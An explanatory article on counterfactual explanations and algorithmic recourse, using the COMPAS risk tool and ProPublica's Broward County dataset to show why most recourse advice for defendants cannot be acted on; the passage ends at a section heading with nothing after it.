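# Algorithmic recourse on the COMPAS recidivism dataset: what counterfactual explanations promise defendants and where they fall short

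## COMPAS, the ProPublica dataset and the models trained on it

A counterfactual explanation tells a person which different facts would have changed a computer model's output. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank's software would have approved the loan if their income had been $3,000 higher. Algorithmic recourse means both a person's ability to get a better decision through actions open to them and the advice on which actions to take. Computer scientists have devised many methods for generating such advice, and they often test them on records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had been scored for their risk of committing new crimes by a commercial product called COMPAS.

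Recourse is hard to offer on criminal records because a defendant cannot undo a conviction, whereas a loan applicant can save money. The name COMPAS also causes confusion because writers use it for three separate things. The first is the tool itself, which agencies buy and apply to real people. The second is the ProPublica dataset, a collection of public records about people the tool had scored, assembled by the American nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. The third is the research models that academics train on that dataset. Recourse experiments use research models because the tool's exact formula is a trade secret, and no court or prison acts on these models' output.

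### The commercial tool

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The company Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, first developed it in 1998. The *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (equivant, 2019) describes a web-based suite with modules for pretrial services, jails, probation, prisons and parole. The tool combines information from 137 questions, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a study of its use in a New Mexico jail. Some answers come from the person's criminal file and others from an interview.

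The answers feed 43 scales. Risk scales predict an outcome such as a new offence, a new violent offence or a failure to appear in court. Needs scales describe problems a caseworker might address, such as substance abuse, unstable housing and a lack of job skills. In its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), Northpointe tells staff to predict with the risk scales and plan treatment with the needs scales. However, one needs scale, for vocational and educational problems, also enters the violent risk score.

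Each risk score is a whole number from 1 to 10 that ranks a defendant against a reference population of offenders, called the norm group. Northpointe sorts the norm group by raw score and divides it into ten roughly equal parts. A defendant who gets a 4 has a higher raw score than about 30% of the norm group and a lower one than about 60%. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. For general recidivism, raw scores in Northpointe's composite norm group run from about −2.8 to 1.9, and the low band ends at −0.4. Agencies choose which norm group to use, so the same answers can produce different scores at different agencies.

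What goes into the score is only partly public. For general recidivism, the score at the centre of most research, Northpointe names the main factors as prior criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. For violent recidivism it gives the form of the equation as well:

violent risk = −w₁ × current age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

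The w's are weights that Northpointe estimated from past cases and does not publish. Northpointe does not list race as an input to either score. The company says that most of the information behind the risk scores is historical, although it also advertises that they include dynamic factors, meaning those that can improve.

Age weighs heavily in COMPAS's violent risk score. To explain results that surprise probation officers, Northpointe describes a hypothetical 51-year-old man with several arrests for violence, a first arrest at 33, and no record of breaking supervision rules. His score is 3. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, it would be 8. This comparison is in effect a counterfactual explanation, but it gives the younger man no way to lower his score except getting older.

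*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the ProPublica investigation that made COMPAS famous, described two defendants with very different scores. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old with four juvenile misdemeanours who had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter, scored 8. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old shoplifter with convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3. Two cases cannot establish which input made the difference, but when the reporters analysed thousands of scores, they found that age was the strongest predictor of a higher score.

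### Where agencies use it now

COMPAS is still widely used, in hundreds of American jurisdictions according to Severson. In Wisconsin, among the best documented of these, staff completed 29,181 assessments in the year to June 2025, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025). In the state's prisons, the risk level guides which programmes a person enters, how soon and how intensively, and staff also use it when reviewing the person's classification. For people under supervision in the community, it guides how closely an agent watches them and responds when they break a rule. Wisconsin's risk levels refer to the next three years, whereas Northpointe built its original general recidivism scale around two.

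In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, jail staff run COMPAS within 72 hours of a person's admission and use the result to set a custody level. Anyone who leaves before then never gets a score. In Massachusetts, the Department of Correction uses COMPAS, while the parole board and the probation service each use a competing product, according to the state's *Risk and Needs Assessments Dashboard FAQs*, current in 2026. Massachusetts prison staff assess needs only for people scored as medium or high risk.

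Evidence of current use in courtrooms is thinner. Angwin and colleagues reported in 2016 that Fort Lauderdale's courts used the scores in setting bond. That same year, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could consider the scores at sentencing if warnings accompanied them. In 2025, the Wisconsin corrections department still lists support for presentence reports among the software's functions, but it doesn't say how many reports include a score. The best-documented recent uses are therefore in custody, treatment and supervision. The ProPublica dataset, by contrast, comes from the days just after an arrest.

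### The ProPublica dataset

ProPublica chose Broward County because it was a large jurisdiction that used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions and because Florida has strong open-records laws. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters built the dataset. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then downloaded around 80,000 criminal records, dated up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and added jail and prison records. They matched people to records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, they found that 3.75% were matched wrongly.

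ProPublica's *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'* provides the results as a set of files. The most relevant file here covers two-year recidivism and has 53 columns and one row for each of 7,214 people. Few researchers use all the columns. Responsibly's *Demo*, a tutorial for a fairness software package, uses a typical selection: the severity of the current charge, the number of prior offences, age, sex, race, the COMPAS scores and the two-year outcome. The data on race come from the sheriff's office's records. In the subset of 6,172 people that ProPublica used for its main regression, 51% were Black, 34% were white and 81% were men.

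ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores and court records, but not the questionnaire answers defendants gave interviewers about drugs, friends, work or school. Research models trained on the dataset therefore lack much of the information COMPAS used, including things a defendant might have some power to change.

The outcome column records whether the person was a recidivist within two years. ProPublica counted someone as a recidivist if they were booked into jail for an alleged offence committed after the crime that led to the COMPAS assessment. It excluded traffic tickets, some municipal violations, arrests for missing a court date and charges for crimes that predated the assessment. The label is thus a record of arrests. Police arrest some people who did nothing and never catch others who did offend, so nobody observes the true rate of reoffending. If officers watch one neighbourhood more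 closely than another, its residents will look more prone to crime in the data than they are. The recorded rate also depends heavily on the measure used. Of the people who left Wisconsin's prisons in the fiscal year 2022, 43.7% were rearrested within two years, but only 28.3% were convicted of a new offence.

The file also contains a mistake that inflates its recidivism rate. The criminal records stopped on 1 April 2016, so only people assessed by 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica removed people assessed after that cut-off only if they had no new arrest. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found this by plotting the assessment dates. The file has 998 people assessed after the cut-off, all of them recidivists, and including them raises the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Researchers had by then used the data for three years,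 and Barenstein knew of no earlier paper that had pointed out the error.

### Research models and their two labels

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, such as "likely to be rearrested" and "unlikely to be rearrested". Researchers usually use software to fit the rule to past cases with known outcomes. Each recorded fact the rule uses, such as age or the number of prior offences, is a feature. Most classifiers compute a probability and compare it with a threshold, often one half. A person above the threshold gets the unfavourable output, and a counterfactual explanation describes a version of that person who would have scored below it.

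Barenstein's correction matters for recourse because the extra recidivists make the overall odds of rearrest in the published file about 1.44 times too high. If the 998 extra recidivists resemble the others in their features, a person who gets a 50% chance of rearrest from a model trained on the published file would get about 41% from one trained on the corrected file. With a threshold of 50%, that correction would move the person from the borderline to comfortably below it, where they need no recourse advice. Some of the people a recourse method is meant to help may therefore have an unfavourable prediction only because of a data-processing error.

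Researchers train models on this dataset to predict either later rearrest or the COMPAS score itself, usually reduced to low versus medium or high. Models that predict the score are attempts to imitate the commercial tool without access to its inner workings.

ProPublica modelled the probability of a medium or high COMPAS score with a logistic regression, which adds up a number for each feature and converts the total into a probability. The total starts at −1.526. Being under 25 adds 1.308, each prior offence adds 0.269, and a misdemeanour charge in place of a felony subtracts 0.311. The model also has terms for sex, race, being over 45 and later rearrest. Rearrest was unknowable at the time of scoring, but ProPublica included it to test for racial disparity among people with similar outcomes, not to build a tool for prediction. For a 24-year-old white man with a felony charge, two prior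 offences and no later rearrest, the total is 0.32, which gives a 58% probability of a medium or high score. The probability falls to 45% if he has no prior offences, and to 27% if he has the two priors but is 30.

With a threshold of one half, "had you had no prior offences, the output would have been low" is a correct counterfactual for this model. As a claim about COMPAS, it is a conjecture, based on the fact that Northpointe's software gave low scores to most defendants with his profile and no prior offences. The conjecture could easily be wrong for him, because the software also had his interview answers and the regression did not, but it does concern the score that a judge would have seen.

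The same sentence from a model of rearrest describes who was arrested again in Broward County between 2013 and 2016, and implies nothing about the score COMPAS would have assigned. A defendant who wanted to know why the tool had rated him high would learn nothing reliable from it. Neither sentence establishes that changing the feature would have altered what he went on to do, which is a causal question that neither model was built to answer. When a paper reports recourse "on COMPAS", readers need to know which label the model was trained to predict in order to interpret the advice.

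### The dispute over error rates

The dataset owes its fame to an argument about race. A false positive, in this setting, is a person whom the tool rated as higher risk and who was not rearrested within two years. A false negative is a person whom it rated low and who was. ProPublica treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk" and counted the errors separately for Black and white defendants. These are the rates that follow from its counts:

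| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Rated medium or high, among those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low, among those rearrested (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those rated medium or high | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score. Angwin and colleagues concluded that the tool was biased against Black people. Northpointe disputed this and, as Barenstein recounts, defended the scores with different measures. It argued that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it, and on the kind of comparison in the table's last row, a medium or high score was about equally predictive for both groups. ProPublica's own test of ranking accuracy gave almost identical results,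 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. ProPublica did find that high scores distinguished risk somewhat better among white defendants. White defendants with a high score were 3.61 times as likely to be rearrested as those with a low score, compared with 2.99 times for Black defendants, but the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

Both sides had their sums right. The quantities are tied together by an identity that holds for any classifier:

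false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the group's base rate, the share of its members who are rearrested, and v is the share of people with higher scores who are rearrested. Suppose v is 60% and the false negative rate is 35% for both groups. The base rates in the table then imply false positive rates of about 46% and 28%. As long as the base rates differ, a tool that makes errors cannot equalise all of these measures at once, so someone has to choose which one matters.

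The data-processing error barely affects ProPublica's side of this argument, because the false positive rate depends only on people who were not rearrested, and Barenstein's correction removes none of them. The correction does lower the share of higher-scoring people who were rearrested, so the figures in the last row overstate that share. A more basic concern applies to every row, because the base rates are rates of arrest. If police were quicker to arrest Black residents for the same conduct, policing would account for part of the difference in base rates used in the identity.

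### Who makes the decision

Judges, parole boards and prison staff decide whether to release or detain someone, and the COMPAS score is one piece of information among several. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' slides on the tool, *COMPAS*, list "In/Out Decision Tool" among the things that COMPAS is not. Northpointe expects staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases and encourages them to override it when they do. At the Bernalillo County jail the rate was about 4.8%. According to the *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017), two Michigan judges who received COMPAS results in presentence reports said that the information had not altered their sentences, but that they had used it to fit the conditions of probation to the person. Such self-reports are weak evidence, since a judge may not notice a score's influence, but they are consistent with the purpose for which the presentence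 reports included the scores.

The clearest cases of a good score that did not help come from parole hearings in New York. For the Vera Institute of Justice study *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, Heller, Green and colleagues (2021) read 168 transcripts of hearings that ended in denial. In 85% of them, the person had low COMPAS scores for violence and arrest. The board gave the original crime as its only reason in 60% of the denials and as one of its reasons in another 30%. The commissioners seldom told people what to do differently before the next hearing. People can therefore already have the score a recourse method would aim for and still stay in prison. The figures don't measure how often a low score leads to release, because the researchers looked only at denials and everyone in the sample was serving a life sentence.

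New York's rules require the parole board to give an individual reason when it departs from a low score. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S1861*, from the 2025–26 session, would make the risk assessment presumptive evidence of a person's risk of reoffending. A lower score would then help a prisoner more than it does today, though the board could still override it with a detailed explanation. Another bill, *An Act to amend the executive law and the correction law*, would prohibit the use of artificial intelligence in parole determinations.

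## What a counterfactual explanation is and how it is computed

The New York parole commissioners seldom told people what to do differently before their next hearing. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed a standard kind of statement that would supply this information for decisions that software makes or informs. The statement, called a counterfactual explanation, gives the feature values behind the model's output and other values that would have changed the output if everything else had stayed the same.

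At the time, lawyers were debating whether the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues argued that it contains no such binding right, but that organisations should provide counterfactuals anyway, for good outcomes as well as bad ones. They said a counterfactual would help a person understand why a decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result in future.

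This proposal doesn't require the person to know how the software works. Wachter and colleagues demonstrated it on a small neural network, a model built from layers of simple connected units. Nobody could follow a decision by reading even this network's 941 adjustable weights, but the counterfactual for one person fits in a sentence. A company can also provide that sentence without publishing its formula, which would suit the makers of COMPAS. Someone must still compute the counterfactual by running the model on altered inputs.

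A counterfactual explanation can provide one of these benefits without the others. "If you had been 46, your score would have been low" may be accurate and help a 30-year-old man understand the model, but it is useless to him as advice. It gives him grounds to contest the score only if his recorded age is wrong or he can argue that age should not count.

### A small worked example

Here is an invented model of the kind that researchers train on the ProPublica dataset:

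score = −1.1 + 0.2 × prior offences + 0.8 if under 25 − 0.6 if over 45 + 0.3 if male + 0.3 if the charge is a felony

The model rates anyone above zero as high risk. A man of 30 with three prior offences and a felony charge scores −1.1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.1, so he is just over the line. Any one of four changes would bring him under it:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Two prior offences instead of three | −0.1 |
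| A misdemeanour charge instead of a felony | −0.2 |
| A woman instead of a man | −0.2 |
| Over 45 instead of 30 | −0.5 |

All four are correct counterfactual explanations of the same output. He cannot act on the first three, and he can meet the last only by waiting 16 years. Together, they show that the model gives his sex the same weight as the seriousness of his charge, which he could not have learned from any one of them.

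With so few features, people can search for counterfactuals by hand. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), participants could use sliders and buttons to edit a COMPAS defendant's age, sex, race, charge and record and see how the prediction changed. More complicated models need an automatic search.

### Finding the nearest counterfactual

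Many altered inputs would flip a model's output, and most of them are uninformative. The man in the example would also be low risk as a woman of 50 with no record, but that comparison tells him little about what tipped the balance. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change that works. Write x for the person's actual features, x′ for an altered version, f for the model and y′ for the desired output. The task is then to

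minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ for which f(x′) = y′

where d measures the distance between the two versions. In words, the software considers every input that the model would class as desired and picks the one closest to the real person.

In practice, Wachter and colleagues turn the condition into a penalty and minimise a sum:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term grows as the output gets further from the target y′, and λ sets its weight. The software adjusts x′ in small steps to lower the total, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. The search can get stuck where every small step raises the total, even though a lower total exists elsewhere, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

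The formula for d needs some care because features come in different units, and a difference of one prior offence is not comparable with a difference of one year of age. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD, which measures how much people typically vary. Suppose five people have 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9 prior offences. The median is 2, their gaps from it are 2, 1, 0, 2 and 7, and the median gap is 2, so the MAD is 2. The person with nine offences hardly affects it. The distance is then

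d(x, x′) = sum over all features of |x′ − x| / MAD

A change therefore counts as smaller if the feature varies a lot between people. Adding up absolute rather than squared differences also tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which makes them easier to explain.

Wachter and colleagues used data on law students to show how much this choice matters. Their network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and law school admission test score. It predicted a below-average result for one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 28. With a plain sum of squared differences, the counterfactual that reached an average prediction was a white student with a grade average of 5.3, well outside the normal range, and a test score of 28.9. With the MAD formula, it was a white student with the original grade average and a test score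 of 33.5. The first formula mostly changed the grade average because grade averages are small numbers, so even an absurd increase added little to the distance.

The ProPublica dataset poses a further problem because the MAD of a yes-or-no feature is zero, as Papantonis and Belle (2022) note in *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models*. Most people share the more common value, so the typical gap from the median is zero, and distances cannot be divided by it. A common solution is to count any change of category as a distance of 1. This treats a change of sex as equal to a change of charge, and makes the weight of either relative to a prior offence arbitrary.

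In the invented model, the way distance is measured can change the explanation. If the 30-year-old man has five prior offences, his score rises to 0.5. Three fewer offences would bring it down to −0.1, and so would being over 45. If the MAD of prior offences is 2, removing three of them counts as a distance of 1.5 and changing age group as 1, so the nearest counterfactual concerns his age. Other software divides by the feature's full range, which is 38 in one version of the ProPublica data. Removing three offences is then a distance of about 0.08, so the explanation concerns his record. If the software only counts how many features change, the two options tie, and the result depends on an arbitrary detail of the program.

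Researchers often use such a distance as the recourse cost, a number meant to represent how hard a change is. The MAD gives little support for that reading because it measures how much people differ from one another, not how easily one person can change.

The formulas also treat features as independent, so one can change without the others. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly because people can use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes, and a mistake in one entry need not come with a mistake in another. This defence is sensible for data like ProPublica's, where the reporters' spot check found some people matched to the wrong records. It is much weaker when counterfactuals are used as advice about how to live, because a change in one part of a person's life usually comes with changes in others.

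### DiCE and the search for variety

A single counterfactual may happen to involve something the person cannot change. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore built DiCE, a program that returns a varied set in the hope that at least one member will be useful. It minimises

average penalty for missing the desired output + λ₁ × average distance from the person − λ₂ × diversity of the set

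The penalty falls to zero once a counterfactual is safely past the model's threshold, so it doesn't push the search towards extreme cases. DiCE measures diversity as the determinant of a matrix with an entry of 1 / (1 + distance) for each pair of counterfactuals. For a set of two, the determinant is 1 − 1 / (1 + distance)², which is 0 if the two are identical and 0.75 if they are one unit apart, and approaches 1 as they move further apart. The diversity term spreads the set out, while the distance term pulls it back towards the person. Mothilal and colleagues chose λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1 after trying a range of values.

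They acknowledge that their distances do not measure how difficult a change is, since a university degree is hard to get however many people have one. Users can supply their own weights or prevent the program from changing certain features.

One of their four test datasets was ProPublica's. They trained models to predict rearrest within two years from five features: age group, sex, race, number of prior offences and degree of the charge. Both a linear model and a small neural network were right 67% of the time. About 55% of the people in the training data had no recorded rearrest, so predicting "no rearrest" for everyone would have been right about as often. DiCE's output can be entirely faithful to a model like this even though the model predicts rearrest rather poorly.

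Mothilal and colleagues then requested up to ten counterfactuals for each of 500 people. They scored the methods partly on validity, the share of proposed counterfactuals that flip the model's output, and counted duplicates only once. DiCE's validity was close to 100%. With the neural network, no rival method found more than six counterfactuals for any person. With the linear model, a rival designed for such models found at most four. The ProPublica data was the hardest of the four datasets, which Mothilal and colleagues attributed to its having only one numerical feature, the number of prior offences. The other four features allow only 72 combinations.

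Ten counterfactuals are not ten options, however. The model has no inputs apart from those five, so every member of the set must alter the person's age, sex, race, charge or past. Their published example is a Black woman over 45 with ten prior offences and a felony charge, whom the model expected to reoffend. DiCE returned four versions of her that the model did not expect to reoffend:

- white, with everything else the same
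- male, with no prior offences
- Hispanic, with no prior offences
- facing a misdemeanour charge, with nine prior offences

In Mothilal and colleagues' summary, she would have got bail if she had been Caucasian or if the charge had been a misdemeanour, although the misdemeanour version also has one fewer prior offence. They write that these features "do not really lead to actionable insights" because she cannot easily change them. In their view, the counterfactuals still accurately show when she would have been out on bail, and raise the question of whether the model is racially biased.

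The remark about bail goes too far, since this was a research model that no judge used. The point about bias is well founded at least for the first version, which changes only her race and so proves that this model's output for her depends on race. That holds whether or not it makes sense to imagine her with a different race and an otherwise identical life. The Hispanic version is much weaker evidence, because DiCE's diversity term rewards changes of category even when the output would have flipped without them, and the step that removes needless changes covers only numerical features. Removing ten prior offences may have been enough to flip the output.

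A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the model ignores race either. In the law school example, the MAD formula produced counterfactuals that changed race for Black students but not for white students, though all of them came from the same network. Papantonis and Belle found a similar problem when they trained a decision tree, a model that works through a series of yes-or-no questions, on the ProPublica data to rate people as low or high risk. The tree gave a low rating to a 33-year-old white man with two prior offences and no juvenile felonies. According to the first counterfactual, he would have been rated high if he had had at least one juvenile felony. When they required the number of juvenile felonies to stay at zero, the new counterfactual was that he would have been rated high if he had been a woman. The tree's dependence on sex was not visible from the first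 counterfactual alone. Wachter and colleagues themselves think that statistical analysis of many decisions is probably a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of individual ones.

### MACE and the provably nearest counterfactual

DiCE searches by small steps, so it needs a model whose output changes smoothly, and it cannot guarantee that no closer counterfactual exists. In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020) avoided both limits with techniques that engineers use to prove software correct. Their program, MACE, translates the model into a logical formula. One path through a decision tree, for example, becomes a statement that certain conditions hold and the output is 0. MACE adds a formula requiring the altered person to lie within a distance δ of the real one. It then passes the formulas to a solver,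 a program that either finds values satisfying all of them or proves that none exist.

MACE measures distance on a scale from 0 to 1 and first checks for a counterfactual within 0.5. If the solver finds one, the next check is within 0.25, and if not, within 0.75. Each check halves the interval in which the shortest distance can lie, so ten checks narrow it to less than 0.001 and 17 to less than 0.00001. MACE ends with a counterfactual and a proof that none exists below a stated distance. Restrictions on what may change are added as further formulas, for instance that the altered race must equal the actual race or that the altered age must be at least the actual age.

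Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on 5,278 people from the ProPublica dataset, using the same five features as DiCE. They trained four types of model and, for each, sought counterfactuals for 500 people with an unfavourable output. MACE found one for every person. A rival method for tree-based models also found one for everyone when the model was a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote), but for only 74% of people when it was a single decision tree.

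MACE's counterfactuals for COMPAS were on average only 21% closer than those of other methods, compared with the 70% and 75% that Karimi and colleagues obtained on two financial datasets. The simplest of the other methods looks up the most similar real person in the dataset with a favourable output. MACE improved on that by only 1% to 8%, depending on the model and the distance measure, because a dataset with five coarse features and thousands of people usually contains somebody close to the best possible answer. MACE was also far slower. For the neural network, it took roughly one to four minutes per person, while the lookup took less than half a second.

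Karimi and colleagues infer that MACE's counterfactuals would take significantly less effort to follow because they are nearer. The inference fails on the ProPublica data whenever the nearer counterfactual changes race or lowers age. They noticed that many counterfactuals altered age, race or gender, but they published no count of such changes for COMPAS.

Karimi and colleagues did count changes of age on one of the financial datasets, where a random forest predicted income. When they measured distance by the number of features changed, the nearest counterfactual altered the person's age in 13% of cases. The share was 20% when they used the average size of the changes and 84% when they used the largest single change. In some cases the person would have had to become younger. When they prohibited changes of age for the people affected, the distance to the nearest counterfactual doubled under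 the average-size measure and rose by 9% and 33% under the other two. These percentages don't carry over to COMPAS, but they show on real data, as the invented model did by arithmetic, that the distance formula can determine whether a person hears about their age or about something else.

### Whether people understand the explanations

Mothilal and colleagues tested how well counterfactuals convey a model's behaviour by using a simple program in place of a human reader. The program used only the original person and the counterfactuals, and gave each new case the classification of whichever was most similar. On the ProPublica data, it reproduced the model's behaviour near the original person better than LIME, a popular tool that approximates a complicated model with a simple one. The counterfactuals therefore contain useful information about the model, but the test does not show whether people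 can extract it. Mothilal and colleagues call for studies with human participants to find out.

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment in which 160 crowdworkers judged the fairness of a model trained on COMPAS data. The experiment compared four styles of explanation. The "sensitivity" style was counterfactual and described which changes would have led to a different classification. The others presented similar cases, the influence of each feature, or the outcomes of people in the same demographic groups. According to *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the field, counterfactuals and similar cases were better at exposing differences in how fairly the model treated different people. Feature influence and demographic comparisons made participants more confident that they understood the model, which led them to see it as fairer.

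This is decent evidence that counterfactuals help people notice unfair treatment. It is weaker evidence that they help people understand a model, because the experiment measured judgements of fairness, not comprehension, and people can feel confident about a model without being able to predict what it will do. The participants were also bystanders, not defendants, and there appears to be no direct replication. The review describes an earlier experiment, from 2018, in which people who saw several styles of explanation rated decisions as less fair when the explanation presented similar cases than when it was counterfactual. The two studies group the styles differently, so the effect of an explanation probably depends a good deal on how people encounter it.

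Judges are another audience for counterfactual explanations, and the one study of judges is discouraging. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight sitting state judges who regularly used the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool that computes risk from nine facts about a defendant. The judges thought aloud while making release decisions about invented defendants. They then saw which single changes to a defendant's record would have altered the tool's recommendation, and could revise their decisions.

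The counterfactuals did not alter the judges' decisions. At first the judges mistook the changes for real events in the defendant's life, despite a tutorial and comprehension questions. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, reasoning that they had to decide about the person in front of them. Explicit coaching on how to use the information made no difference. The study had only eight judges and did not use COMPAS, but the judges' reactions were very consistent. Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training explains them. Judges routinely ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, but they have no practice in asking what a program would have recommended for a defendant with a different past.

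## Which recorded facts a defendant can change

Most counterfactuals on the ProPublica data would require the defendant to have a different past, which is impossible. Of the four counterfactuals for the 30-year-old man in the invented scoring model, the only one he can reach without someone else's help is being over 45. Recourse researchers therefore ask whether a proposed change is actionable, meaning that the person could achieve it from their current situation.

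*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) formalizes this idea. It describes a person by a list of feature values, x, and an action by a list of changes, a, so that someone who takes the action ends up at x + a. The action set A(x) contains every change open to a person who starts at x. A counterfactual x′ is actionable for that person if x′ − x belongs to A(x). A feature is immutable if no action can change it, as with race. Some features can change in only one direction, such as age and highest degree earned, which can only increase.

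A counterfactual can be near and plausible without being actionable. It is near if it differs little from the defendant's actual description, and plausible if the altered person resembles people in the data. For the man of 30, having two prior offences instead of three is a small difference, and men of 30 with two prior offences are not unusual, but he cannot reduce the number of offences in his past. A counterfactual can also be actionable without being near or plausible, since he could live to 90 and be convicted 30 more times.

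In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) distinguish two questions a rejected loan applicant might ask: what profile would have got them the loan, and what actions would have given them that profile. They reviewed more than 50 technical papers and found that the vast majority addressed only the first.

### Searching among possible actions

Ustun and colleagues confine the search to the action set. The task becomes to

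minimise cost(a; x) over all actions a in A(x) for which f(x + a) is the desired output

They solve it for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the invented model does. The software lists the permitted changes to each feature, such as one or two more years of age, and gives each change a variable that is 1 if the person makes it and 0 if not. Immutable features get no variables. The solver can choose at most one change per feature, and the chosen changes together must move the total across the threshold. This is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers, and standard solvers handle it well. On credit data, the solver took less than a tenth of a second per person.

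The solver either returns the smallest change that works or proves that none does. DiCE may fail to find a change that works even when one exists.

For audits, Ustun and colleagues suggest measuring the difficulty of a set of changes by the largest percentile shift in any one feature. A value of 0.25 means the person must move at least 25 percentiles on some feature, for example from the median income to the 75th percentile. By default, this measure treats a given shift as equally hard for every feature, though an expert can supply other weights.

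Suppose the action set for the invented model, where a score above zero means high risk, allows age and prior offences to increase but holds sex and the current charge fixed. Offending again would raise the score of the man of 30, now 0.1, so he can become low risk only by getting older. He does so at 46 if he has committed no more than two further offences by then. A man of 23 with the same record scores 0.9. At 25 he loses the 0.8 points added for youth, but he is still high risk at 0.1 and has to wait another 21 years to become low risk.

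The same rule gives very different results for other men. A 24-year-old man with two prior offences and a felony charge goes from 0.7 to −0.1 on his next birthday without doing anything. A 30-year-old man with six prior offences and a felony charge also scores 0.7, but his score falls only to 0.1, at age 46, so the solver would report that no action exists. A woman with the same record and charge would reach −0.2 at 46, so in this model being male keeps his score from ever falling below zero.

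Ustun and colleagues prove that everyone has recourse under a linear classifier if every feature is actionable and the classifier does not give everyone the same output. They also prove that nobody has recourse if every feature is immutable. When some features are actionable and others are immutable, recourse can depend on the person and on choices that the model's builders may regard as routine. In one of their credit experiments, some people had no recourse because the model used a feature recording whether they had ever defaulted on a loan. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with one recording whether the person has defaulted recently, which can improve with time.

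The same repair would work on criminal records. If the invented model counted only offences from the past five years, the 30-year-old man's score would drop to −0.1 as soon as one of his three offences was more than five years old. He might wait a year or two instead of 16. Researchers would need to test whether the change made predictions worse, but in the credit experiment some models that gave everyone recourse were almost as accurate as the best one.

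### The features one by one

The table applies the definition to the features that research models most often take from the ProPublica dataset. An expungement is a court order that removes an entry from a person's record.

| Feature | Can it change? | Who or what can change it | Usual effect on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Fixed | Nobody | None |
| Sex | Fixed, as recourse researchers treat it | Nobody | None |
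| Age | One-way, upwards | Time | Lowers it |
| Number of prior offences | One-way, upwards, apart from expungement or correction | The defendant can add to it; a court or records office can remove an entry | Raises it |
| Juvenile offences | Fixed for an adult, apart from expungement or correction | A court or records office | Lowers it if an entry disappears |
| Degree of the current charge | Open to change | The prosecutor, sometimes after negotiation | Lowers it if a felony becomes a misdemeanour |
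| Days in jail | One-way, upwards, until release | The judge who sets bail, and anyone able to pay it | Depends on the model |

Only two entries in the table can change with time or through the defendant's actions. He gets older, and he may commit further offences. If a model never lowers the predicted risk for further offences, finding recourse therefore only requires checking its prediction at his future ages. Even then, recourse may come too late, since a change that takes 16 years cannot affect a bail decision made days after an arrest.

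A neural network or a collection of decision trees can rate a person with five prior offences as slightly lower risk than the same person with four, because of chance patterns in the data. A program whose only rule for this count is that it can rise might then recommend another crime. Whoever writes the software must therefore make a moral judgement about which possible actions people should not take, and leave those out of the action set.

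The degree of the charge is the most promising entry in the table, but it is mainly the prosecutor's decision. If the prosecutor reduced the 30-year-old's charge to a misdemeanour, his rating would immediately change to low risk. He can ask for this through his lawyer, but he cannot make it happen. Researchers who mark the charge as actionable are in effect assuming that the prosecutor will agree. Days in jail raise a similar problem, since a judge sets the bail and the defendant's savings often determine whether he can pay it. Part of the jail stay may also come after the COMPAS assessment, in which case a model that uses it relies on information that was not available when COMPAS produced its score.

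### Proving that a prediction is fixed

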